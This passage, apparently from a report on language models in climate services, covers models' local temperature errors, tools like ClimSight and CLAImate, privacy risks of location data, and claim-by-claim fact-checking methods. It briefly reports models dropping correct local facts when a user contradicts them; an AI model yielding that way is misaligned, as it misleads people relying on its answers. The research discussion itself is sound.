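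Take a made-up town at 2,200 m where the true July average is 10 °C. GPT-5's average error at that height is +7.27 °C, so its answer would typically be about 17 °C. A developer could subtract 7.27 °C from every answer for towns at this height, but the errors also vary from place to place. The typical error left over would be

√(8.49² − 7.27²) ≈ 4.4 °C

GPT-OSS 120B would typically answer 13 °C, and correcting its bias would leave a similar error of about 4.7 °C.

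With temperature falling 6.9 °C per kilometre of elevation, GPT-5's warm error is about what it would get by placing the town a kilometre too low. Some of the difference may arise because an ERA5 value represents the whole grid cell, while mountain towns tend to lie in valleys, where it is warmer. GPT-5 might be closer to the temperature in the town than the table suggests, though the study didn't test this.

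Place names helped some models and not others. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that leaving out the city, region and country raised the RMSE by 27% on average, but the average increase across the 13 pairs of results in their table is about 18%. The RMSE rose by 22 to 57% in six configurations, including GPT-5-mini and Gemma 27B, and changed by about 1% or less in the other seven.

The researchers also asked the models how much July had warmed at each point between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96 °C, close to the 1.05 °C in ERA5, but its answers for individual points had almost no correlation with the observed warming there. Some smaller models answered about 0.8 °C almost everywhere. A reader who asks how much their town has warmed may therefore get a figure close to the global average instead of a local one.

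The test covered one month and one variable, and counted every grid point equally, which gives extra weight to the far north, where the points are closer together. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) also reports an intermittent error in ERA5's near-surface temperatures that may be more widespread in earlier decades. Such an error is unlikely to explain a 7 °C difference in a 30-year average, but it could matter more for a warming of about 1 °C.

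### Newer models still need a map

Nobody seems to have repeated the July test on the models of late 2026. The closest recent test, *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026), is about streets. It has 82 questions about West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana, such as how far it is by bike from one building to another. GPT-6 Luna got 3.1% right without tools and 99.3% when it could query a map database. Letting it reason for longer made little difference. The correct answers came from the same map data as the tools, so the 99.3% shows that the model used the tools well, not that the map was accurate.

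In a smaller trial, two models converted place names in four cities to coordinates and back. They were often wrong by hundreds of metres or several kilometres, and they generally did worse in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York. For a question about flooding, an error of that size could put a house on the wrong side of a river.

### ClimSight

ClimSight, a prototype climate service led by Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute, gives the model local data before it answers. Kuznetsov, Jost and colleagues, in *Transforming climate services with LLMs and multi-source data integration* (2025), describe how it works:

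1. The user enters a question and the coordinates of a place.
2. Software looks up the address and checks whether the point is on land.
3. A model checks that the question concerns a decision affected by climate.
4. The system collects data on the place, including its elevation, soil, land use and past disasters. It also retrieves passages from the IPCC and other reports, and temperature, rainfall and wind from climate simulations.
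5. A "smart agent", a model that can use several search tools, finds out which conditions matter for the question, such as the temperatures a crop needs.
6. A model combines all of this into a report.

The simulations have a resolution of 9 km for 2020–2049 but 100 km for 2070–2100. A 100 km cell covers more than 120 times the area of a 9 km cell, so an answer about 2080 is much less local than one about 2040, even if it is worded just as precisely.

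In the paper's main example, a user asks about growing wheat near Marrakech. ClimSight retrieved simulated August averages of 35.11 °C for the 2020s and 36.77 °C for the 2040s, and a crop database gave wheat's absolute maximum as 27 °C. GPT-4o wrote that the August temperatures "approach" this maximum, although they exceed it by 8 to 10 °C. The model in SimulRAG also often chose the wrong word to describe correct numbers. ClimSight's report also gives no growing season. If local farmers harvest their wheat before August, as is usual for wheat sown in autumn, the August figures hardly matter.

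The same database lists 15 to 23 °C as the best temperatures for wheat. The made-up mountain town's true July average of 10 °C is too cold, but GPT-5's typical answer of 17 °C would make the town look ideal.

The researchers evaluated ClimSight with 30 questions about randomly chosen places. A model compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5 on completeness, accuracy, relevance, and clarity and coherence.

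| Set-up | Accuracy | Mean of the four scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5 with ClimSight | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o with ClimSight, no smart agent | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o with ClimSight | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| o1-mini with ClimSight | 4.0 | 4.3 |

The comparison favours ClimSight because ClimSight, running on OpenAI's o1 model, also produced the reference answers. The researchers checked those answers, but an answer based on the same data will resemble them more closely. The researchers had also tuned the system on the 30 questions. No outside experts scored the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that specific numbers, such as seasonal temperatures, are still hard to check.

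None of the four scores covers uncertainty. GPT-4o alone often gave broad statements such as a warming of "1-5 °C", which the researchers consider of little use for a detailed assessment. ClimSight's August figures have two decimal places and no range, though a farmer may indeed find a range as broad as GPT-4o's unhelpful. Rewarding detail can make this lack of uncertainty information worse. *SCORE* (2026) grades answers about hazards to infrastructure partly on how specific they are about the hazard, location, time and intensity. An answer that gave a date and street for an invented flood would do well on that measure, so a separate check would be needed to establish whether the flood happened.

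A 2026 version of ClimSight calculates more of its figures with ordinary software. Grassi, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Large Language Models with Climate Indicator Computation for Next-Generation Climate Services*, added a tool that can compute more than 200 standard indicators, such as the length of droughts, from a set of climate projections. They compared a plain model, the tool, ClimSight, and ClimSight with the tool. A model and human experts scored the answers, and the experts did not know which system had written them. The gains over the plain model were largest in practical usefulness and reporting uncertainty, when the system could compute indicators. Adding background information did not automatically make answers more credible. Their conference abstract gives no scores, so the size of these gains is unknown.

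A model given the right local facts may not stick to them. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) gave eleven models a brief on the local geography of places in three cities and put a false statement in the user's question. Several models reproduced the brief accurately but then abandoned it when the user contradicted it. A model could likewise abandon local flood data when a homeowner insists that their street has never flooded.

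### From a forecast to advice

Many people want to know what to do about a local forecast, and telling them takes more than the right figure. *S2SSERVICEBENCH* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts for the coming weeks and months. Its more than 150 cases came from a working climate service and covered ten products, such as drought maps and tropical cyclone outlooks. For each case, a model had to read the forecast and fill in short fields, then write guidance for action, then a longer analysis for planning. Scores run from 0 to 1.

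| Model | Reading the forecast | Guidance | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Grok-4 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The columns can't be compared directly because the reading task had definite answers, such as the period or region at risk, while a model graded the other two tasks on six qualities. The low reading scores are still worrying, since guidance based on the wrong week or region can be useless even if it is well written. GPT-5.2's reading score ranged from 0.14 for tropical cyclones to 0.83 for extreme rainfall, so its overall score is a poor guide to its performance on a particular hazard.

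GPT-5.2's advice mostly agreed with the forecast it was given, but was weaker on when to act, whether the action was feasible, and how to allow for uncertainty. Its planning reports on tropical cyclones averaged 4.3 out of 5 for agreement with the evidence, 0.8 for uncertainty and 0.1 for timing. They scored 0 for feasibility in every case, which suggests that they left the subject out, possibly because the required format didn't prompt for it.

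Letting the models plan in several steps and search the web did not reliably help. For guidance, scores fell from 0.64 to 0.61 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.51 to 0.43 for Claude. For planning, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.51 to 0.56 and Claude fell from 0.42 to 0.34. Li and colleagues did not test whether the advice improved anyone's decisions, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the test.

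Flood advice for a single house is especially hard to get right. *NORA* (2026), which describes an automated research system, includes a study of houses on US barrier islands. Methods that used one fixed value for each input underestimated the damage per house by about 70% at the median, compared with a method that allowed for uncertainty, but they still ranked the houses correctly. A chatbot using such a method could therefore correctly identify a house as among the most exposed in the area but greatly underestimate the cost of the damage. *A Topology-Guided GeoAI Agentic Framework for Urban Flood Screening* (2026) found that its model's recommendations could also overstate the evidence. Nobody has yet compared the framework's results with real floods.

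### What a local service learns about people

ClimSight needs a question and a pair of coordinates. It queries outside services for the address, elevation, soil and other facts about the place, and uses OpenAI's models to write the report. Several organisations may therefore receive the location of a user's home. CLAImate, which uses Met Office and NASA data for its flood projections, takes a city instead of coordinates. But some services collect more personal facts, as Remshard and colleagues' questionnaire did.

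Precise coordinates can identify a building. One LimoBench question gives the coordinates from a friend's phone and asks which building she is in. The request is harmless, but the same lookup could turn a climate service's stored questions into a list of homes whose owners are worried about flooding.

A model can also use a profile to guess things the user never mentioned. In *InsurAgent* (2025), a model correctly ranked made-up people by how likely they were to buy flood insurance, using only a difference in age or education. This shows that the model captures general tendencies, but doesn't establish that it can determine whether a particular person is insured. An insurer or salesperson could still use such guesses to choose whom to approach.

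Flood data can affect people who never used the service. *Training-free retrieval-augmented generation with reinforced reasoning for flood damage nowcasting* (2026) turns an area's records into a short text for a model, including the number of flood claims in the past 50 years. The same record for a single house could lower its price or raise its insurance premium. The NORA study's results for each property are available in a repository, so other researchers can check the work, but if the files identify the properties, anyone can look up a neighbour's estimated damage. However, a buyer or tenant has good reason to want this information, which the owner may prefer to hide.

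Some knowledge belongs to a community more than to any one person. Doblas-Reyes and colleagues list Indigenous knowledge as one source of regional climate information, and it may be especially valuable where weather stations are scarce. If residents tell a service which springs keep flowing in a drought, and the service tells everyone who asks, outsiders might start using the springs, and removing the residents' names would not prevent that harm.

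*Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues, 2026) argues that privacy problems arise when services combine climate data, which are not personal, with socio-economic data or data collected by citizens. It also identifies a privacy risk in building European services on foreign AI systems. These claims rest on expert judgement rather than measured harm. The four researchers scored 72 risks and opportunities themselves and often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and the usual minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667. They rated social and legal risks as milder than political ones. No study seems to have counted how often a climate chatbot has exposed someone's home or a community's knowledge.

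### Asking for less, and sharing less

The simplest safeguard is a coarser location. Each decimal place removed from a latitude makes it ten times less precise.

| Decimal places | Spacing from north to south | Roughly enough to find |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 m | A building |
| 3 | 110 m | A street |
| 2 | 1.1 km | A neighbourhood |
| 1 | 11 km | A town |

For a question about summer heat on flat land, coordinates rounded to one decimal place are usually precise enough, since ClimSight's finest climate data have a 9 km resolution. In the mountains, rounding could move the point 500 m higher or lower, which would change the temperature by about 3.5 °C, so the service could ask for the altitude separately. Rounding protects people less in remote areas, where an 11 km square may contain a single farm.

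Answering a question about flooding may require the exact location of a house. The user could look up the house on an official flood map and give the chatbot only the risk category. This is data minimisation, which means collecting only the data a task requires. A service can also do this internally. The software that looks up a temperature needs the coordinates, but the model that explains it may need only the figure, its range and the name of the region.

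Running the model on the user's own computer would avoid sending the question to an AI company. *AutoCF* (2026), a tool for simulating floods, does this with a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Ordinary software calculates all the scientific results first, so the model only has to explain them. This also helps accuracy, because small models contain little information about particular places. When ClimSight's developers tried Gemma 7B, it generally couldn't connect coordinates with the features of a place. But running the model locally doesn't keep the user's location private if the software around it still sends the coordinates to outside map services.

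One person's agreement is not enough to share community knowledge, because sharing it can affect everybody who depends on the land. A service would have to ask whoever the community recognises as entitled to decide, and agree with them on who may see the information and for what purpose. The community should also be able to withdraw its permission later, which is a reason to keep such knowledge in a separate retrieval collection with restricted access. A developer can delete a document from a collection much more easily than they can remove what a model has learned from it in training.

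## Checking a finished answer against its sources

A service can also look for faults after the model has written an answer and before the reader sees it. Most automated checks follow the same steps:

1. A model splits the answer into atomic claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself. "It will keep rising" becomes "Global mean sea level will keep rising".
2. Software searches the sources for passages related to each claim. If the service uses retrieval, it can start with the passages already in the prompt.
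3. A second model runs an entailment check. It takes a passage and a claim, and estimates how likely it is that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
4. The service accepts the claim, corrects it or withholds it.

Suppose the claim is "scientists have no doubt about the figure" and the passage says that the IPCC has medium confidence in its ranges. A good checker might assign a probability of 3% to support, 85% to contradiction and 12% to neither. The service then needs a threshold for accepting a claim, such as a probability of support above 50%. A higher threshold lets fewer unsupported claims through but also rejects more supported ones.

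A checker's accuracy also depends on how it combines results from several passages. Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, compare each claim with the ten most relevant snippets in a collection and keep it if at least one supports it. The snippets have at most 128 words because small entailment models are less accurate on longer text. But each added comparison is another chance to accept an unsupported claim. If each of ten irrelevant snippets had an independent 5% chance of being mistaken for support, an unsupported claim would be accepted about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The rule also keeps a claim that one snippet supports and another contradicts, which can easily happen when a single study disagrees with an IPCC assessment.

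### The faulty London answer, claim by claim

Here is what a careful checker should conclude about the made-up London answer, using only the IPCC's sea-level paragraph.

| Claim | Verdict | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The sea will be higher by 2100 | Supported | Accept |
| The rise will be a metre | Not supported as stated | Correct: add the range and the emissions scenario |
| That figure is for London | Left open | Find a local figure |
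| Scientists have no doubt about it | Contradicted | Correct |
| Melting land ice contributes | Left open | Search other sources |
| Warming water expands | Left open | Search other sources |
| The Thames overtopped at Greenwich in March 2019 | Left open | Withhold unless a source turns up |
| It flooded 340 homes | Left open | Withhold unless a source turns up |

The check catches all four deliberate faults, partly because the answer is so crude. A more lenient checker might accept "a metre", since the paragraph contains the figure 1.01 m.

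If the service withheld everything the paragraph doesn't support, the reader would learn only that the sea will be higher by 2100. Correcting the claims keeps more of the answer, but the model has to write new text, which needs another check. In SimulRAG, most of the explicit errors occurred when the model rewrote a claim to match the correct simulator output.

A subtler answer can pass the check and still mislead:

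> *Made-up example:* Global mean sea level is virtually certain to keep rising this century. The IPCC gives a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres for the rise by 2100, with medium confidence.

The IPCC gives that range, with that likelihood and confidence, so a checker could reasonably accept every claim. But the range applies only to very high emissions, and a very strict checker might object that this condition is missing. Even that checker would have to accept "If emissions are very high, the sea will probably rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres", which fully agrees with the source. A reader who sees only that sentence still won't learn how much smaller the rise would be with deep emissions cuts.

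The splitting step can also remove a condition from the answer. If a model reduces the same sentence to "The sea will rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres", the checker tests a claim that is not in the answer. Samarinas and colleagues trained their splitting model to preserve context and qualifiers, because models of that size often failed to produce claims that made sense on their own.

### FActScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) turned the claim-by-claim check into a widely used score. For a single answer, the score is the answer's faithfulness to a large reference collection. A model's FActScore is the average over only the questions it answers, so a model can raise its score by declining more often.

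Min and colleagues had three AI systems write short biographies of 183 people, and human checkers compared the claims with Wikipedia. They found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from Perplexity, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts. Checking claims instead of sentences mattered because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

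The score depends on three assumptions, which the open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025), also makes:

- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the collection supports a claim.
- All claims matter equally.
- The collection does not contradict itself.

Birth dates and job titles come close to meeting these conditions, but climate projections often don't. A collection might contain both the Met Office's original sea-level range for London and its corrected one, so a claim could pass or fail depending on which one the search finds. People may also disagree about whether "a metre" is a fair rounding of 0.63 to 1.01 m. Min and colleagues advise against using the score for nuanced or debatable facts, or with sources that often conflict.

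Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so researchers also built automated checkers. For each of the three systems, the best checker's overall score was within 1.4 percentage points of the human checkers' score. A close overall score doesn't show that a checker judged individual claims correctly, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in an average. For example, a checker that marked a random half of the claims as supported would give every system 50%, which is only 7.5 points from the human checkers' score for InstructGPT and 8.3 from their score for ChatGPT.

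A researcher comparing two models may need only their average scores, but a climate service has to decide whether the sources support each claim it shows a reader. ChatGPT was more accurate than a smaller model at checking individual claims, but most of its mistakes came from accepting unsupported ones.

FActScore also doesn't measure omissions. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, a short biography of Mary I of England gets a high score. It says that she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she got it back and became queen.

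### Checking what is missing

Samarinas and colleagues add a measure of coverage. A person or a model first lists the aspects a good answer should include. After the entailment check, a model matches the answer's claims to these aspects, and coverage is the share of listed aspects that the answer includes.

They then combine coverage with factuality, which here means the share of claims that the collection supports. With equal weights, this is

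combined score = 2 × factuality × coverage ÷ (factuality + coverage)

The combined score is low if either part is low. The faulty London answer included one of the five important points listed earlier for the IPCC paragraph, so its coverage is 0.2. With one of its eight claims supported, its faithfulness is 0.125 and its combined score is 2 × 0.125 × 0.2 ÷ 0.325, or about 0.15. "Sea level will go on rising this century" has perfect faithfulness but the same coverage, so it scores only 0.33. The full formula has a setting that gives more weight to one part or the other.

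The measure's scores correlated only moderately with people's judgments of coverage. When a model wrote the list of aspects, the correlation was 0.50 using a fixed collection of web pages and 0.62 using live web search. Lists written by people did no better. Samarinas and colleagues also used their measure to compare four models, but all 28 scores are exactly 0.020 higher with web search than with the fixed collection, which real measurements would be very unlikely to produce. I would not rely on that comparison, though the method is still sensible.

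The measure can detect only what its list of aspects covers. For the sea-level paragraph, the list would have to include the condition, for example "the range of 0.63 to 1.01 m applies to very high emissions". A tailored service could keep one core list for all readers and add aspects for particular readers, such as the possibility of a 2 m rise for an engineer designing a sea wall.

Another weakness is treating all claims as equal. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All claims are equal, but some claims are more equal than others*, report that current measures tend to be insensitive to missing or false key information. Dejl, Barry and colleagues, in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, study three automated ways to find missing information, one of which uses entailment checks. A service could similarly reverse the usual check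 and test whether the answer supports each important point from the source.

### CLAImate's built-in check

CLAImate, the prototype for the British public, is one of the few tailored climate systems with a built-in entailment check. It shows the user nine charts on topics including past warming, flood risk, future temperatures and actions that cut emissions. GPT-4 adapts the text beside each chart to the user's education and climate knowledge, and the prototype uses local data for London. After each chart, the user gets a question, and GPT-4 classifies the user's reply as an answer or a different question.

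If the user has asked something else, the system goes through these steps:

1. A search tool finds relevant passages in a collection of climate reports.
2. GPT-4 writes a reply from them.
3. An entailment model called DeBERTa V3 compares the reply with the source data.
4. If the reply scores below 0.5, GPT-4 writes a new one.
5. The system shows the reply and returns to the next part of the story.

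Rashik and colleagues describe this check only for replies to users' questions. The text beside the charts, the most heavily tailored part, doesn't seem to go through it. They also don't make clear what the 0.5 measures. If it is the share of claims that pass, a reply could reach the user with half its claims unsupported.

Rashik and colleagues tested the entailment model on two public collections of sentence pairs, where it chose the right label for 66.4% of the pairs in SNLI and 60% in SciTail. A simpler method, which only measured how similar the sentences were, got 39.6% and 33.7%. SNLI has three possible labels and SciTail has two, so random guessing would get about 33% and 50%, and the entailment model was not far above chance on SciTail. The researchers call their model competitive for its size but report that larger models reach 94.7%.

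Rashik and colleagues then calculated a FActScore for replies to questions from a set of 3,426 climate questions. Replies that had passed the check averaged 70%, so about three in ten of their claims had no support in the reference material. Some of those claims may still be true. The researchers give no score for the replies before the check, so readers can't tell how much the check helped.

Seven visualisation researchers tried the system first. They liked the personal narrative but sometimes found there was too much text. One felt that the system didn't care about their question and just wanted to return to its story. The team changed the prompts and moved some text onto the charts. Seven of the ten UK residents who then tried the new version found the story and charts relevant to their local experience. The team also concluded that participants understood climate risks better afterwards,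 but there was no comparison group. The team plans a larger study with four versions: tailored to the person, to the place, to both or to neither. That design could separate effects that Remshard and colleagues' experiment could not.

### Why SNLI says little about climate text

SNLI's sentences describe everyday scenes in photographs. A typical problem is whether "a man plays a guitar on stage" supports "a man is making music". SciTail is closer to the subject because it comes from school science questions, but its texts are still single sentences. A climate checker has to recognise that a range belongs to one emissions scenario, that "likely" has a defined meaning, or that a global mean isn't a figure for London, and a model could do well on SNLI but miss all of these.

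A single accuracy figure also combines two different mistakes. A checker can accept an unsupported claim, which misleads readers, or reject a supported one, which makes the answer less complete.

The ClimateCheck competitions give a better idea of how checkers perform on climate science. *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025) describes the first, held in 2025. The organisers took climate claims from existing collections and reworded them as 435 short statements in the style of tweets. Competing systems had to find relevant abstracts among 394,269 publications and decide whether each one supported the claim, refuted it or did not contain enough information. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second competition, which had the same test claims and about three times as much training data.

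| System | Share of known relevant abstracts found in its top five | Verdict score (F1, maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner in 2025 | 0.451 | 0.725 |
| ClimateSense (2026) | 0.443 | 0.740 |
| Organisers' baseline (2026) | 0.403 | 0.679 |
| DFKI-IML (2026) | 0.352 | 0.620 |

The best 2026 system was hardly better than the 2025 winner, despite the extra data. The scores in the middle column understate how well the systems did. Each test claim has about six known relevant abstracts on average, so five results often can't include them all. Systems also got no credit for relevant abstracts that the annotators hadn't judged. The verdict scores cover only the abstracts each system found, so the systems were not all scored on the same pairs.

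The most common mistake was to treat an abstract as supporting a claim when it didn't contain enough information to judge it. ClimateSense did this for 27% of such claim-abstract pairs, the baseline for 29% and DFKI-IML for 48%. DFKI-IML also marked 39% of refuting abstracts as supporting. These errors are a serious weakness when checking tailored answers, because a retrieved passage is often on the right topic but doesn't support the particular claim.

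The task is hard for people too, though the annotators agreed fairly well (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Some claims also don't suit this kind of check. The two systems that Abu Ahmad and colleagues examined were worst at refuting claims that climate solutions won't work or that climate science is unreliable. Claims of the first kind are often about economics or values, and the evidence for checking the second kind comes from the science those claims attack.

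### What still gets through

To see how such mistakes affect a reader, suppose a checker accepts 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. The second figure is close to ClimateSense's error rate. The table shows the result for 100 claims.

| Unsupported claims before the check | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Unsupported share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
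| 10 | 81 | 3 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 72 | 6 | 7.7% |
| 50 | 45 | 15 | 25% |

The same checker gives much less protection when the original answer is worse. If 20 in 100 original claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, an answer with ten accepted claims has about a 55% chance of containing at least one unsupported one. The last row may be the most relevant to tailoring. When GPT-5.2 had a reader profile, about half of the explanations it added to Chan and colleagues' health summaries went unverified, although many may have been true.

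Writing a new draft after each rejection, as CLAImate does, adds another risk. Suppose the model can't answer a question correctly, so every draft is wrong, and the checker accepts each wrong draft with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one of five drafts gets through is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A checker that stops 80% of wrong drafts therefore lets a wrong answer reach the reader 67% of the time. Rashik and colleagues mention no limit on the number of drafts, and without one, a wrong draft would eventually get through.

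Real drafts are not independent, because they come from the same model and usually the same passages. If the model keeps repeating an error that the checker recognises, fewer wrong answers will get through, but an error the checker can't recognise will pass in the first draft.

The outlook is better when some drafts are right, but not by as much as one might hope. Suppose one draft in five is right, the checker accepts 90% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones, and the service keeps trying until something passes. The share of delivered answers that are wrong is

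(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

A service should therefore limit the number of drafts, perhaps to two, and then tell the reader that it couldn't find a reliable answer. It could also show the source passage. For Zyskind's rebuilt answers, the checks instead come before a template produces the text.

### Climinator and other model judges

A large model can replace the small entailment checker and give reasons for its verdict. Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues built such a system, called Climinator, and described it in *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (2024). A version appeared in *npj Climate Action* in 2025 as *Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models*.

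Climinator first splits a claim into parts. Several models, called advocates, then assess it separately, each using a different collection: the IPCC's reports, documents from the World Meteorological Organization, or one of two sets of scientific articles. One version also includes GPT-4 without documents. Another model, the mediator, combines the advocates' verdicts. If the verdicts conflict, it sends the advocates more questions and starts another round.

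The researchers compared Climinator's verdicts with those of climate scientists on 170 claims from the website Climate Feedback.

| Number of possible verdicts | Climinator | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two (correct or incorrect) | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Five | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Seven | 62.9% | 49.7% |

The reported precision and recall imply that only 14 of the 170 claims were in the "correct" group, so a system that called every claim incorrect would have agreed with the scientists 92% of the time, compared with Climinator's 97%. Climinator accepted only three of the 156 incorrect claims. But fact-checking sites mostly examine doubtful claims, whereas most claims in a decent chatbot's answer are true. The finer scales are more relevant to oversimplification because they separate "mostly accurate" from "imprecise". On those scales, Climinator disagreed with the scientists more than a third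 of the time.

Climinator and the scientists disagreed, for example, about the headline claim that the Amazon is near a tipping point of switching from rainforest to savannah. Climinator rated it "mostly accurate", with a caveat about timing. The scientists rated it "imprecise", because it lacked context and made the change sound more immediate than the underlying study supported. Climinator also rated a longer version of the claim, which the scientists had considered too, as "mostly accurate", even though it flagged one figure that the evidence did not fully support. Its advocates had found plenty of support for the general idea, which made the missing context easy to overlook.

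The mediator reached a verdict after the first round for all of these 170 claims, so the advocates never needed to debate. In a separate test, the researchers added an advocate that argued for climate denial. They report that the system still reliably moved towards the scientific consensus.

How well a model judge agrees with experts depends on the task. Chan and colleagues' checking model usually agreed with medical experts on whether passages supported a claim. Judging how far a conclusion overstates its evidence seems harder, since a human annotator often disagreed with Singha Roy and colleagues' judging model.

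Bigger models aren't always better at judging claims, either. In *Enhancing LLMs for Governance with Human Oversight*, Allaham, Lokmanoglu and colleagues (2025) had 16 models sort false or misleading climate claims into types, such as "climate impacts are not bad". An older, much smaller system trained on experts' labels did better than GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best, after $107 of training on about 23,000 expert-labelled paragraphs. On social media posts, it was about as reliable as two experts with over 20 years of experience. Newer general models may have closed this gap. In ClimateCheck 2026, the ClimateSense team got better verdicts from a large model without special training than from a small one they had trained for the task.

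### Human raters with help from a model

People can judge qualities that a claim-by-claim check misses. Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, developed a rating scheme with eight dimensions. Four concern presentation (style, clarity, linguistic correctness and tone) and four concern content (accuracy, specificity, completeness and uncertainty).

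The evaluation used 300 questions, with 100 taken from popular Google searches, 100 from a website about climate myths, and 100 that GPT-4 generated from Wikipedia articles. In autumn 2023, seven models answered the questions in three or four sentences each. Three people with a relevant education rated each answer, aided by criticisms GPT-4 had written for each dimension. For the content dimensions, GPT-4 had to support its criticisms with quotations from Wikipedia.

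All the models did worse on content than on presentation. In a later experiment, Bulian and colleagues told GPT-4 about the rating criteria before it answered. The table shows GPT-4's average ratings, where 5 is the best.

| Dimension | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the criteria | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.33 | 4.10 | −0.23 |
| Clarity | 4.34 | 4.24 | −0.10 |
| Linguistic correctness | 4.43 | 4.29 | −0.14 |
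| Tone | 3.34 | 3.59 | +0.25 |
| Accuracy | 3.77 | 3.92 | +0.15 |
| Specificity | 3.29 | 3.46 | +0.17 |
| Completeness | 2.72 | 2.97 | +0.25 |
| Uncertainty | 2.73 | 2.92 | +0.19 |

Naming the criteria improved the content a little and made the writing slightly worse. Completeness and uncertainty still scored lowest, partly because the answers were short and partly because the models used space on general remarks that the question didn't call for.

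Raters found more problems when they could see GPT-4's criticisms. To test whether these problems were real, the researchers wrote 30 examples with one known fault each. At least two of the three raters spotted the fault in 77% of the examples with the criticisms and in 60% without them. The difference is about five examples, so chance could account for some of it. Raters might also report faults that don't exist because of wrong criticisms. They did not seem to follow the criticisms blindly, since they gave higher ratings when they found them unhelpful.

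Bulian and colleagues also compared the ratings with a source check, in which raters judged whether passages from Wikipedia supported the one to three key points in each of GPT-4's answers. The results had almost no correlation with the ratings for completeness (−0.02), uncertainty (0.002) or even accuracy (0.03). The lack of correlation with completeness makes sense, because a source check covers only what the answer includes. The result for accuracy is more surprising, but it may be partly due to disagreement among raters and to the limited evidence, since GPT-4 had chosen the Wikipedia article itself. Even so, a service shouldn't assume that a well-supported answer is a good one.

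These models are several generations old, so the ratings are mainly of historical interest. The eight dimensions are still useful, but Bulian and colleagues did not test tailored answers, which they expected to be harder to evaluate.

### Do the tests match what people ask?

A checker can do well on a test and still be poorly prepared for users' questions. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared ClimaQA, a test of about 3,100 questions based on graduate textbooks, with 6,070 climate questions and requests that people had sent to chatbots. A model labelled each one by its topic, the user's purpose and the form of answer it called for.

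The share of questions about atmospheric science is about 63 percentage points higher in ClimaQA than among real users. ClimaQA has almost no questions about climate policy and the energy transition, which users often ask about. About 60% of its questions ask for a fact, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often want advice or help with writing. More of its questions are multiple-choice or call for brief answers, while users usually need paragraphs or lists. The differences in purpose and form remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at atmospheric science, so the choice of topics doesn't explain them.

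The comparison covers only one benchmark, despite the paper's general title. Half of the users' questions came from a climate chatbot for the French public, but the topics in two large collections of ordinary chatbot conversations were very similar. Liu and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation, so they would have missed personal details that people mentioned later, which makes their data less informative about tailoring.

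The other tests in this section have different gaps. ClimateCheck and Climinator check public claims about climate, many of them false, rather than a chatbot's mostly true answers. Bulian and colleagues' 100 questions from Google searches are closer to what people ask, but the answers had to be much shorter than many users want.

Advice is especially hard to check with entailment. Suppose somebody asks whether to buy a ground-floor flat near the Thames, and the model replies, "I'd choose a higher floor, because London's sea level could rise by more than a metre by 2100 and the Thames Barrier will stop working in 2070." A checker can compare the sea-level figure with the Met Office's range, which goes up to 1.16 m under high emissions. It can also reject the claim about the barrier, since the Environment Agency expects the barrier to protect London until 2070, which doesn't mean it will fail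 that year. But no passage can support or contradict "I'd choose a higher floor". Whether that is good advice depends on the flat, the buyer's plans and the price, so testing this kind of answer requires people who can judge the recommendation as well as the facts behind it.
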